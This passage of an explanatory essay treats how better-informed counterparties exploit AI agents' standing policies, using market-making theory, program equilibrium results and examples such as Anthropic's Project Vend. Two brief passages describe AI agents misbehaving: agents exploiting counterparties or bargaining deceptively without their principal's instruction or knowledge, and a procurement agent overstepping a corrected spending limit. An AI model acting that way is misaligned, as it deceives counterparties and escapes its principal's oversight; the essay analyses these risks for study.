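# How better-informed counterparties exploit the standing policies of AI agents

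## What a standing policy is and how an informed counterparty profits from it

A standing policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for how an agent will respond to what another party does, and it stays in force until someone changes it. A price tag is a simple example, since the shop will sell to anyone who pays the marked amount. Other examples are an insurer's premium table and an instruction that tells an AI purchasing agent to accept any quote under $500. Such rules take little effort to apply, and they are easy to trust because a customer can see beforehand what will happen and an auditor can check afterwards whether it did.

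A standing policy also has a weakness. Someone who understands the policy and knows something it leaves out can choose to deal with the agent only when the agent will lose. Economists have studied this problem for decades in insurance, used cars and stock exchanges. AI agents (here, mostly programs built on language models that plan and act on someone's behalf) now face it too, because firms have started to let them deal with outsiders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes AI agents that negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators such as DHL and Ryder. It also describes pricing systems that change retailers' prices many times a day in response to competitors.

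### The basic terms

The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of a deal. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for their users, pits each agent against a program with an elaborate standing policy. The program opens at a set figure. After each rejection or counter-proposal, it concedes a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and its cap, and it accepts any proposal within that cap. The cap rises if the agent produces evidence that counts under the policy, such as a receipt within the return window, and it can rise again if the agent escalates the complaint. Suppose the program opens at $20, has a cap of $100 and concedes a quarter of the gap each time. Its offers then run $20, $40, $55, $66.25, and an agent that sees only these figures has to guess the cap. An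 agent that knows the policy asks for $100 at once and gets it. The cap is the program's reservation price, the worst price it would still accept, which a negotiator usually needs to keep hidden.

A commitment is stronger than a policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A shop with price tags has a standing policy but little commitment, since it can print new tags tomorrow. Commitment lets other people plan around a rule, but it can also keep the rule running after its owner has noticed that it loses money.

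Private information is information relevant to a deal that only one side has. It leads to adverse selection, the tendency of people to accept an offer mostly when it is bad for whoever made it.

### Three ways to be better informed

A counterparty may know the agent's policy, know facts the policy does not reflect, or be able to act before the agent can revise it.

The American restaurant chain Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal is an everyday example of a standing policy. Hammond and colleagues cite it as a commitment that others could exploit by adapting to it, and news reports blamed it for driving the chain to bankruptcy. Diners needed no special knowledge of the shrimp trade to exploit it, only knowledge of the rule and an appetite. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop for staff in its San Francisco office. During the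 first phase, customers found that the agent gave way when they pressed it. They talked it into providing discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. The agent's instructions didn't tell it to yield to persistent customers, but staff inferred the habit from its behaviour and could exploit it as well as they could have exploited a published rule.

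Used cars are the textbook case of one side knowing more of the facts. The seller knows how the car has behaved and the buyer does not. Hammond and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 that this alone can make a market fail, because a buyer who cannot trust the seller may refuse even a good car. If a dealer has a standing policy of paying $5,000 for any ten-year-old car of a certain model, people will mostly offer him bad ones. Something similar happened in the second phase of Project Vend, when Anthropic staff tried to buy gold bars from the shop below their market value as an arbitrage (buying in one market to resell at a higher price in another). The price of gold is public, so the buyers' advantage was that they had looked it up, while the agent's price might not reflect it.

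When the facts change, a counterparty can profit by acting before a standing instruction is updated. An ordinary investor can leave a limit order with a broker, which is an instruction to buy or sell at a stated price or better that waits until somebody trades against it. *Order flow composition and trading costs in a dynamic limit order market* (1999) explains that the price of such an order stays fixed while public news arrives, so the order can become mispriced and is then more likely to trade at a loss. Traders call a price that has fallen behind the news a stale quote, and trading against it before its owner can withdraw it is called sniping. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving an AI agent. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000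 and corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. The seller in this example does nothing underhand, but a seller who had heard about the correction would have had a reason to close the deal quickly.

These advantages overlap. For example, a counterparty who reads the news a minute before everyone else has private information for that minute.

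### Why an open offer is a free option

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price, called the strike price. A call option is the right to buy, and a put option is the right to sell. The holder uses the right if doing so is profitable and otherwise lets it lapse. Because the holder can only gain from having it, an option normally costs money.

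Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, applied this to the market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy at one posted price (the bid) and sell at a slightly higher one (the ask). They treated posting these quotes as writing a put and a call to a better-informed trader. As Wei (1994) explains in *Anticipations of Foreign Exchange Volatility and Bid-Ask Spreads*, the offer to sell gives the trader a call option with the ask as its strike price, and the offer to buy gives the trader a put option with the bid as its strike price. Quoting prices by itself therefore loses money, because both options have value and the dealer gives them away for free.

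Dealers survive because some of their customers are liquidity traders, who buy or sell because they need cash or have savings to invest, and who have no special information about where the price is going. Dealers set the spread, the gap between their bid and ask prices, so that gains from these customers cover losses to informed ones. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, argue that a spread can appear even when dealers have no running costs and competition has forced their profits to zero.

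Informed traders take a limit order when the value has moved against the person who left it, who then loses, and they don't take it when the value has moved the other way. A passage quoted in *Derivation of non-classical stochastic price dynamics equations* (2019) describes this as the outcome for limit orders in general, but liquidity traders will sometimes take an order when the trade is good for its owner.

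An open offer binds only the side that made it, so the other side can wait and see before accepting. In Project Vend, by contrast, a product engineer proposed a contract that would have bound both sides to a price for January's onions, set months ahead. Under the draft terms, the shop would pay the difference if onions rose above $0.65 a pound, and the engineer would pay it if they fell below. Such a contract is a bet, and it is fair enough at the right price unless the engineer knows more about onions than the shop does. Another staff member pointed out that the deal would also have broken a 1958 US law.

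### A worked example

Suppose an agent offers to sell an item worth 100 for 101. After the agent sets this price, the item's true value rises by 20 with probability 0.1, falls by 20 with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. Half of the people who arrive know the true value and buy only if it has risen, while the other half don't know it and always buy. The agent's profit on each sale is the price minus the true value.

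| True value | Probability | Profit from an uninformed arrival | Profit from an informed arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1 | −19 | −19 |
| 100 | 0.8 | +1 | 0 (no sale) |
| 80 | 0.1 | +21 | 0 (no sale) |
| Average | | +1 | −1.9 |

The uninformed customers bring in 1 each on average, because the rises and falls cancel out. With the informed ones nothing cancels: they turn up for the loss of 19 and stay away for the gain of 21. Half the arrivals are of each kind, so the average result per arrival is

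0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 19 = 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45.

The agent loses 0.45 per arrival, even though its price is above the item's average value and nobody has lied to it or broken into anything. Everyone who arrives can see the price, but in this example only those who also know the item's value can profit from it.

What price would break even? Call the markup over 100 *m*. The agent gains *m* from each uninformed customer and loses 20 − *m* to each informed one who buys, so it needs

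0.5*m* = 0.5 × 0.1 × (20 − *m*),

which gives 0.55*m* = 1 and a markup of about 1.82. There is another way to arrive at the same number. Out of 100 arrivals, 50 uninformed customers buy an item worth 100 on average, and 5 informed ones buy an item worth 120. The average worth of what the agent actually sells is therefore (50 × 100 + 5 × 120) / 55, or 101.82. Adverse selection is the difference between this figure and 100: the items that leave the shop are worth more than the items in it.

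If the agent also offered to buy, informed people would sell to it only after a fall, and it would have to bid about 98.18, for a spread of 3.64. If the swings in value were 40 instead of 20, the spread would have to double, which fits Copeland and Galai's result that spreads widen as returns become more variable. Leaving the price unattended for longer has a similar effect because the value has more time to move. If the chances of a rise and a fall each go from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss at a price of 101 grows from 0.45 to 1.40 per arrival.

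The weakest assumption is that uninformed customers always buy. Real customers go elsewhere when prices rise. If half of the uninformed customers left at the higher price, two thirds of the remaining arrivals would be informed, and the break-even markup would climb from 1.82 to 3.33, which would presumably drive off a few more. If all the uninformed customers left, the break-even markup would reach 20, where the informed gain nothing by buying and trade stops. A market can unravel this way, as Akerlof described, so an agent cannot always solve the problem by raising its price.

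### Policy exploitation between AI agents

Reid and colleagues use the term "policy exploitation" for the corresponding failure among AI agents, in which one agent identifies a flaw in the counterparty agent and builds a strategy around it. They place it among the failures that arise when several organisations put agents with diverging interests into a shared environment. They think it is most viable where one side has better information or greater capability, because the stronger agent is better able to spot the flaw and act on it. This advantage can also grow over repeated dealings. An agent can exploit a counterparty without its principal's instruction or knowledge. Even if a company has promised to deal fairly, whether it does depends on how its agent interprets its instructions during a negotiation.

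The framework classifies policy exploitation as a "deceptive bargaining strategy", alongside lying about one's position and building trust in order to betray it later. The worked example fits this category poorly, because the informed buyers deceive nobody and the only "flaw" is that the offer stayed open while the value changed. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith, but no observed case of policy exploitation itself.

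Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence of how much an agent gains from capability alone. In it, 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings, and in some runs a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.5) acted for some people and a weaker one (Claude Haiku 4.5) for others. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated their deals as equally fair whichever model had acted for them. These results don't establish that the stronger agents had found a flaw in the weaker ones' policies, since better haggling alone would produce the same figures.

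Reid and colleagues list several remedies for deceptive bargaining in general: human approval of large transactions, reputation systems, periods in which a principal can cancel, and devices that let agents make binding promises. The last is a little surprising, because a binding promise is the sort of thing an informed counterparty can exploit. Hammond and colleagues accept that others can take advantage of an inflexible commitment by adapting to it, but they also hold that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens whoever has it. Three bodies of theory give different advice about what to do.

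Open-source game theory, the study of players that can read each other's code, supports committing openly. Its best-known result, which Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite in *An Economy of AI Agents*, is that such players can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each would otherwise do better by betraying the other.

In market microstructure, the study of how trading works in detail, a standing offer is treated as a free option for counterparties, and economists have measured the resulting losses in real markets. The lesson is that an agent should avoid standing offers by quoting a price only when asked, or by letting each offer lapse before anyone can learn much that the price does not reflect.

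Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules for participants who pursue their own interests. It keeps the agent committed to a policy but changes the policy's terms. According to the revelation principle, which Hammond and colleagues summarise, a designer who can achieve an outcome with strategic participants can also achieve it with rules that make honesty their best choice. The designer can therefore search only among such rules for the one under which the agent loses least.

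## The case for open commitments, from agents that can read each other's code

The advice to commit openly comes from a single game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a version in dollars. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves (defecting) and giving the other person $3 (cooperating). The table shows player 1's payoff first.

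| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets $1 more by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for player 2. So both defect and get $1 each, although they would have gotten $3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

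Suppose each player sends a computer program to play instead. If neither program can see the other, the incentives don't change. Whatever a program computes first, it has to output one of the two moves, and the other program's move doesn't depend on which. So a player who swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one still gains $1.

### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies a game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a set of programs where no player gains by submitting a different one.

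The simplest example is now usually called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $3. If one of them submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets $1 at most. So neither has a reason to switch. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), McAfee had published the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

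CliqueBot is a standing policy that earns its owner more because the counterparty can read all of it. A counterparty who studies the code looking for a way to exploit it finds that the best move is to submit the same code.

Tennenholtz also proved a general result, known as a folk theorem. In any game with finitely many players and moves, programs of this type can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others set out to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is $1. The theorem therefore allows mutual cooperation, but also lopsided deals. One player could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other side commits to cooperating every time, and otherwise always defects. The other side would then average 0.6 × 3 = $1.80, which is still more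 than $1, while the first player would average $3.40. Oesterheld expressed "very mixed feelings" about the theorem to Filan, because it allows so many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. Two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one copy has an extra space or states the same rule in a different order ("if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate"). Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but two companies that write their agents separately would almost never produce the same file.

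### DupocBot and Löb's theorem

A sturdier program would check what the other program will do and ignore how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed programs that try to prove theorems about each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search, called DUPOC (or DupocBot), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks whether any string of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

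The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because a program's text can be coded as a number, and running the program then becomes a calculation.

CooperateBot is a program that ignores its input and always cooperates. A proof of this only has to cite the one line of code that does anything, so DupocBot finds it and cooperates, as long as *k* is large enough. With *k* = 10, the proof wouldn't fit and DupocBot would defect. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for a proof about a program this simple. Against DefectBot, which always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so DupocBot defects.

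When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will. This is surprising because the proof seems to need to contain a proof about the other copy's proof, and so on without end, which can't fit into *k* characters. Both searches would then fail and both copies would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

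The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that condition for every P, but it can when P is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most *k* characters. DupocBot checks every string of that length, so it finds the proof.
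2. Having found the proof, DupocBot cooperates, because its code tells it to. So P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on DupocBot's code, so the formal system can carry them out too. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, Ψ, states, "If this sentence is provable, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose that Ψ is provable. The system can then prove that Ψ is provable, by exhibiting the proof, and combine this with Ψ to prove that the agents will cooperate. The agents find this proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the agents cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, so Ψ is provable and the agents cooperate.

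Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. By Löb's theorem, a patient who knows this and reasons well enough will believe in the cure, so it will work.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so it doesn't directly apply to a program that has to stop searching. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length in 2019. The two programs can differ in spacing, layout and even their values of *k*, provided both limits are high enough.

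### Why no opponent can exploit DupocBot

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so if the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never ends up with $0 while its opponent takes $4, against any opponent and for any *k*. If the opponent's code is too complex to analyse, DupocBot's search fails and it defects, which may cost it a lot, but it still gets at least $1.

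CooperateBot is just as transparent as DupocBot, but its code shows that defecting has no consequences, so anyone who reads it can defect and get $4. Against DupocBot, a reader of the code learns that defecting brings $1 and cooperating in a way that DupocBot can verify brings $3. Red Lobster's unlimited shrimp offer was close to a CooperateBot, since the restaurant kept serving shrimp no matter what the diner did.

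The guarantee covers only the code that DupocBot reads, so if the counterparty shows one program and runs another, the proof is about the wrong program. Oesterheld also told Filan that in practice people usually won't see an opponent's full source code, and that they may have good reasons to keep their own private. Trading firms hide theirs because one firm's gain is largely another's loss. If DupocBot has only partial information about its opponent, the guarantee can fail. Many counterparties also have no source code. The customers who talked Anthropic's shop agent into discounts could study its behaviour, but it had no program of theirs to analyse. Without code to prove theorems about, a DupocBot in its place would turn every customer away.

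I think this objection succeeds against any claim that openness on one side is enough.

When both sides can inspect each other, though, weaker forms of access may be enough. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose representatives examine each other's policies, culture and staff, and then sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate. The document adds no enforcement. If it works, it is because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two existing examples. One is the legal contract, in which each side's commitment depends on the other's. The other is a shop's promise to match competitors' prices, which can help sellers cooperate at their customers' expense by leading them all to charge what a monopolist would.

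### CupodBot and the choice of default

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large, by the earlier Löb argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". This happens even though CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot, since it cooperates by default and, by the earlier soundness argument, never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

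Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This would follow if mirror-image programs had to make opposite moves, since DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then be exploiting it. But symmetry doesn't guarantee opposite moves. Swapping the two moves in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program need not have an equally short counterpart about the other.

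Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by building a suitable formal system. In it, two constants stand for the two moves, and the axioms state that one constant is 0 and the other is 1 without settling which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot will defect. If both found their proofs, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which soundness rules out. Neither therefore finds a proof, however large *k* is, and both fall back on their defaults. DupocBot defects and gets $4, and CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

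The team also wrote out the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong by hand, and the project found a mistake in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, cooperates with CooperateBot. But DIMCID defects against everyone when *k* is large enough.

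The next table converts the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues proved into the dollar payoffs used above. Each number is what the program on the left earns against the program at the top, for large *k*.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

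DupocBot does at least as well as the others in every column except the first, where DefectBot takes $4 from CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including these four, in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots, but no program in the set could out-earn DupocBot in a population of DupocBots. These results cover only eight hand-picked programs, and two of DupocBot's pairings depend on an unsettled question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search fails. Under the less favorable answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

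CupodBot complicates the case for open commitments. Its policy is visible and conditional, but it still loses everything to DupocBot because it cooperates whenever it can't work out what its opponent will do. A purchasing agent has a similar default if it accepts every quote unless a fraud check raises an alarm.

### Simulation as a cheaper alternative to proof

DupocBot also has a practical problem. Nobody could run it as described, because the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more strings of 100 characters than atoms in the observable universe. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't matter to the theorem, so a designer could put the right proof first, and two DupocBots would then cooperate in a fraction of a second. They conjectured that an ordinary computer could manage this with existing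 proof software, even without being given the proof. In 2026, though, Duclaux and colleagues still worked out their results by proving how the programs behave, because running the searches was impractical.

A well-ordered search also helps only if a short proof exists. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which most current AI agents run on.

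The alternative is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result would never finish against another instance of itself, because each would keep starting the other. Oesterheld (2018) fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program called the ε-grounded Fair Bot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the move.

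When two Fair Bots meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability ε, so the average number of nested runs is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 if ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it ran, so the first Fair Bot cooperates too. The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

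The coin makes the Fair Bot slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise sees a defection and copies it, so DefectBot earns on average

4ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

With ε at 5%, a defecting opponent earns $1.15 on average and the Fair Bot gets $0.95. The opponent would earn $3 by cooperating, so defecting is worse for it unless ε is above two thirds, the limit Oesterheld gives. Lowering ε to 1% cuts the defector's gain to 3 cents but raises the average number of nested runs to 99.

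A Fair Bot has to run its opponent's code but doesn't have to analyze it, so its opponent can be a neural network. It can also cooperate with programs built on other principles. Oesterheld shows that Fair Bots and DupocBots cooperate with each other, though CliqueBot cooperates with neither. DupocBot can prove that the Fair Bot will cooperate if DupocBot does, and Löb's theorem then lets it prove that the Fair Bot will cooperate. Two companies could therefore choose different methods independently and still cooperate, which largely answers the worry about brittleness.

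Simulation gets harder with three or more players. If every program runs two others, each run sets off almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so the simulation eventually stops. This shared randomness lets simulation sustain nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Some of those outcomes can't be sustained without it, partly because one player may detect cheating in its simulations while another doesn't, so they fail to punish the cheater together.

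### Conditions on what the counterparty knows

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know the payoffs and are uncertain only about what the other will do. In the earlier worked example, the informed buyers paid 101, as the agent expected, but the item had risen to 120, so proof that they would pay would not have helped the agent.

But an agent that could read its buyers' code could set a better condition: sell only to programs that provably buy whether or not the value has risen. It would then earn 1 per sale on average instead of losing money. Few sellers have the access this requires, and well-informed buyers would have good reason to refuse to give it. Still, according to the argument from open-source game theory, the danger lies in unconditional commitments, such as an offer to sell to anyone who pays, and agents that can read each other's code can make conditional ones.

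## The case against standing offers, from financial markets

A dealer on a stock exchange can't read the code of the people it trades with. It usually doesn't know who they are, because the exchange matches orders by price and arrival time, and whoever meets the posted price first gets the shares. Dealers therefore make the kind of unconditional offer that open-source game theorists warn against, and they do it all day. Economists have modeled what these offers should cost, and exchanges keep records detailed enough to test the models.

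### What a dealer can learn from an order

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders arrive one at a time and the dealer can revise its quotes after each trade, whereas the seller in the earlier worked example set one price and left it. The dealer can't tell informed traders from liquidity traders, but only informed traders decide whether to buy or sell based on what the asset is worth. Any request to buy is therefore weak evidence that the dealer's estimate is too low. To allow for this in advance, the dealer sets the ask at the asset's expected value given that the next trader wants to buy, and the bid at its expected value given that the next trader wants to sell.

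Suppose a share is worth either 80 or 120, with equal odds, and one trader in five knows which. The rest buy or sell at random. If the share is worth 120, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, which is 60% of arrivals. If it is worth 80, only 40% of arrivals buy. So when someone asks to buy, there is a 60% chance that the share is worth 120, and the ask should be

0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 80 = 104.

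By the same reasoning, the bid is 96. This dealer has no running costs and makes no profit, so the whole spread of 8 covers its losses to informed traders.

After selling at 104, the dealer thinks the share is worth 104 on average, so it has no reason to regret the trade. It then raises its bid to 100 and its ask to 107.69. If buyers outnumber sellers by ten, its estimate reaches 119.3. The informed traders have made money, but the dealer has learned nearly all of their information from their orders.

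A dealer that leaves its quotes at 96 and 104 after the first purchase still breaks even on average in this example if it has no competitors. It loses 3.69 on average if the next trader buys and gains 4 if the next trader sells, and buying is just likely enough for the two to cancel out. But if a second dealer revises its quotes to 100 and 107.69, sellers go to the second dealer, which pays more, and buyers go to the first, which charges less. The first dealer keeps only the trades on which it loses 3.69 on average, so a competitor that updates its quotes can make the owner of a standing offer lose money without trading with it.

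### How public news costs a dealer money

Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders know something that the dealer doesn't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that a dealer can also lose money on news that everyone receives at the same moment, even though it can change its price as soon as anyone else can react. Their model of sniping works as follows.

1. Several equally fast trading firms watch the same public signal, such as the price in Chicago of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. One of them posts quotes in New York for a fund that tracks the same index.
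2. The futures price jumps by more than half the fund's spread. All the firms see at once that the New York quote is stale.
3. The owner of the quote sends a message to cancel it. Every other firm sends an order to trade at the old price.
4. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one of them has to come first. Since the firms are equally fast, each has the same chance.
5. With *N* firms, the owner wins the race one time in *N*. Otherwise a rival snipes the quote.

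With five firms, the owner loses 80% of the races, and with twenty it loses 95%. It has the same information and equipment as its rivals, but it is one firm racing against all the others.

Sniping widens the spread, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that ordinary investors trade with the owner four times a minute, that news moves the fund's value by 10 pence once a minute, and that half the spread is 2 pence. The owner earns 4 × 2 = 8 pence a minute from investors. A successful sniper makes 10 − 2 = 8 pence. With five firms, the owner loses that amount in four races out of five, or an average of 6.4 pence a minute, and keeps 1.6. Each rival wins one race in five and also makes 1.6 pence a minute, so no firm wants to change places with another. If the owner quoted a narrower spread, it would earn less than it could by sniping. Posting quotes has no other cost in this example,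 so competition would push the spread to zero if there were no sniping. Instead, investors pay 8 pence a minute, which the five firms share.

A firm can try to win more than its share of races by getting faster, but its rivals can do the same. Firms have built microwave links between cities and put equipment on the rooftops of exchanges. If they all speed up equally, the owner of the quote still loses four races in five. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade, between S&P 500 futures and the fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. They proposed that exchanges process orders in batches instead of one by one.

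In *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, Kuhle (2022) disputes where these opportunities come from. In his model, the jump in Chicago comes from a large investor's order rather than from outside news. The investor has split the order between two exchanges, and one part has arrived before the other. A fast trader sees the first part, buys the shares on the second exchange, and sells them to the investor at a higher price when the rest of the order arrives. Kuhle calculates that an investor in Albany who sent orders to New York and Chicago at the same moment would be exposed to this 96% of the time. The investor bears the loss, since the sellers on the second exchange would have sold at the same prices anyway. Outside news and split orders could both create these opportunities, and a gap between two prices isn't enough to tell which is the cause. But Kuhle's account does little to support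 fixed plans, because the investor loses by following a plan that a faster trader can work out from its first step.

Snipers might also hold back. In *To snipe or not to snipe, that's the question!*, Kokabisaghi, Dorsman and Pauwels (2019) study a related model in which more news can arrive while a sniper's order is on its way, so sniping carries some risk. The traders don't know in advance which of them will end up posting the quotes. If they dislike losses enough, they all do better when each snipes only some of the time. But as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any single trader gains by sniping every time. Kokabisaghi and colleagues show that restraint can survive in repeated dealings if traders use statistical tests to catch those who cheat, though a dealer would be unwise to count on this.

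### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Sniping is hard to measure because ordinary market records omit failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used about 2.2 billion messages that Britain's financial regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The messages covered 43 trading days in 2015 and included the exchange's replies to traders who were too late to trade or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

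In the study, each of the 100 largest companies' shares had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. Races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2. In about 20% of races, the winner was losing money one second later, so sniping is less reliably profitable than it is in the model.

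The cost comes to 0.53 basis points of the trading that takes place outside races (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary savers needn't worry about this, but it is significant relative to the low cost of trading large British shares. The effective spread, which measures how far the prices people pay are from the midpoint between bid and ask, averaged just over 3 basis points. Price movements against the owners of quotes during races equalled 33% of this spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. The saving is less than a third because the owner of a sniped quote still collects the spread on that trade.

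Races accounted for 31% of all the price movement against quote owners. If that 31% equals 33% of the effective spread, then the total movement slightly exceeded the spread, and the average quote earned nothing before any payments from the exchange. Quote owners made a small profit outside races but lost money within them. Even the fastest firms, which could snipe others' quotes, lost money on their own quotes in races.

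Aquilina and colleagues also extrapolate to all the world's stock markets and estimate about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Nine weeks of data from one exchange is a weak basis for a global estimate. The London figures are harder to dismiss. They cover races in which someone tried to cancel a quote as well as races in which everyone was trying to trade against it.

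### A market maker that never updates its prices

Some dealers don't try to cancel their offers at all. An automated market maker is a program that trades with anyone at prices set by a public formula from its current holdings. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example, the second version of Uniswap, which consists of under a thousand lines of public code. It is an unusually pure standing policy, because nobody can change it once it is running, not even its programmers, and it doesn't look up prices elsewhere and can't refuse a customer.

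The money comes from depositors, called liquidity providers, who put two assets into a pool and share the fees that traders pay. Uniswap's formula requires the product of the two amounts to stay the same after each trade, leaving fees aside. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (a cryptocurrency) and 200,000 digital dollars. The product is 20 million, and the pool's price for a very small trade is 200,000 / 100 = $2,000 per ether. If someone buys ether, the pool has less of it and more dollars, so the price goes up.

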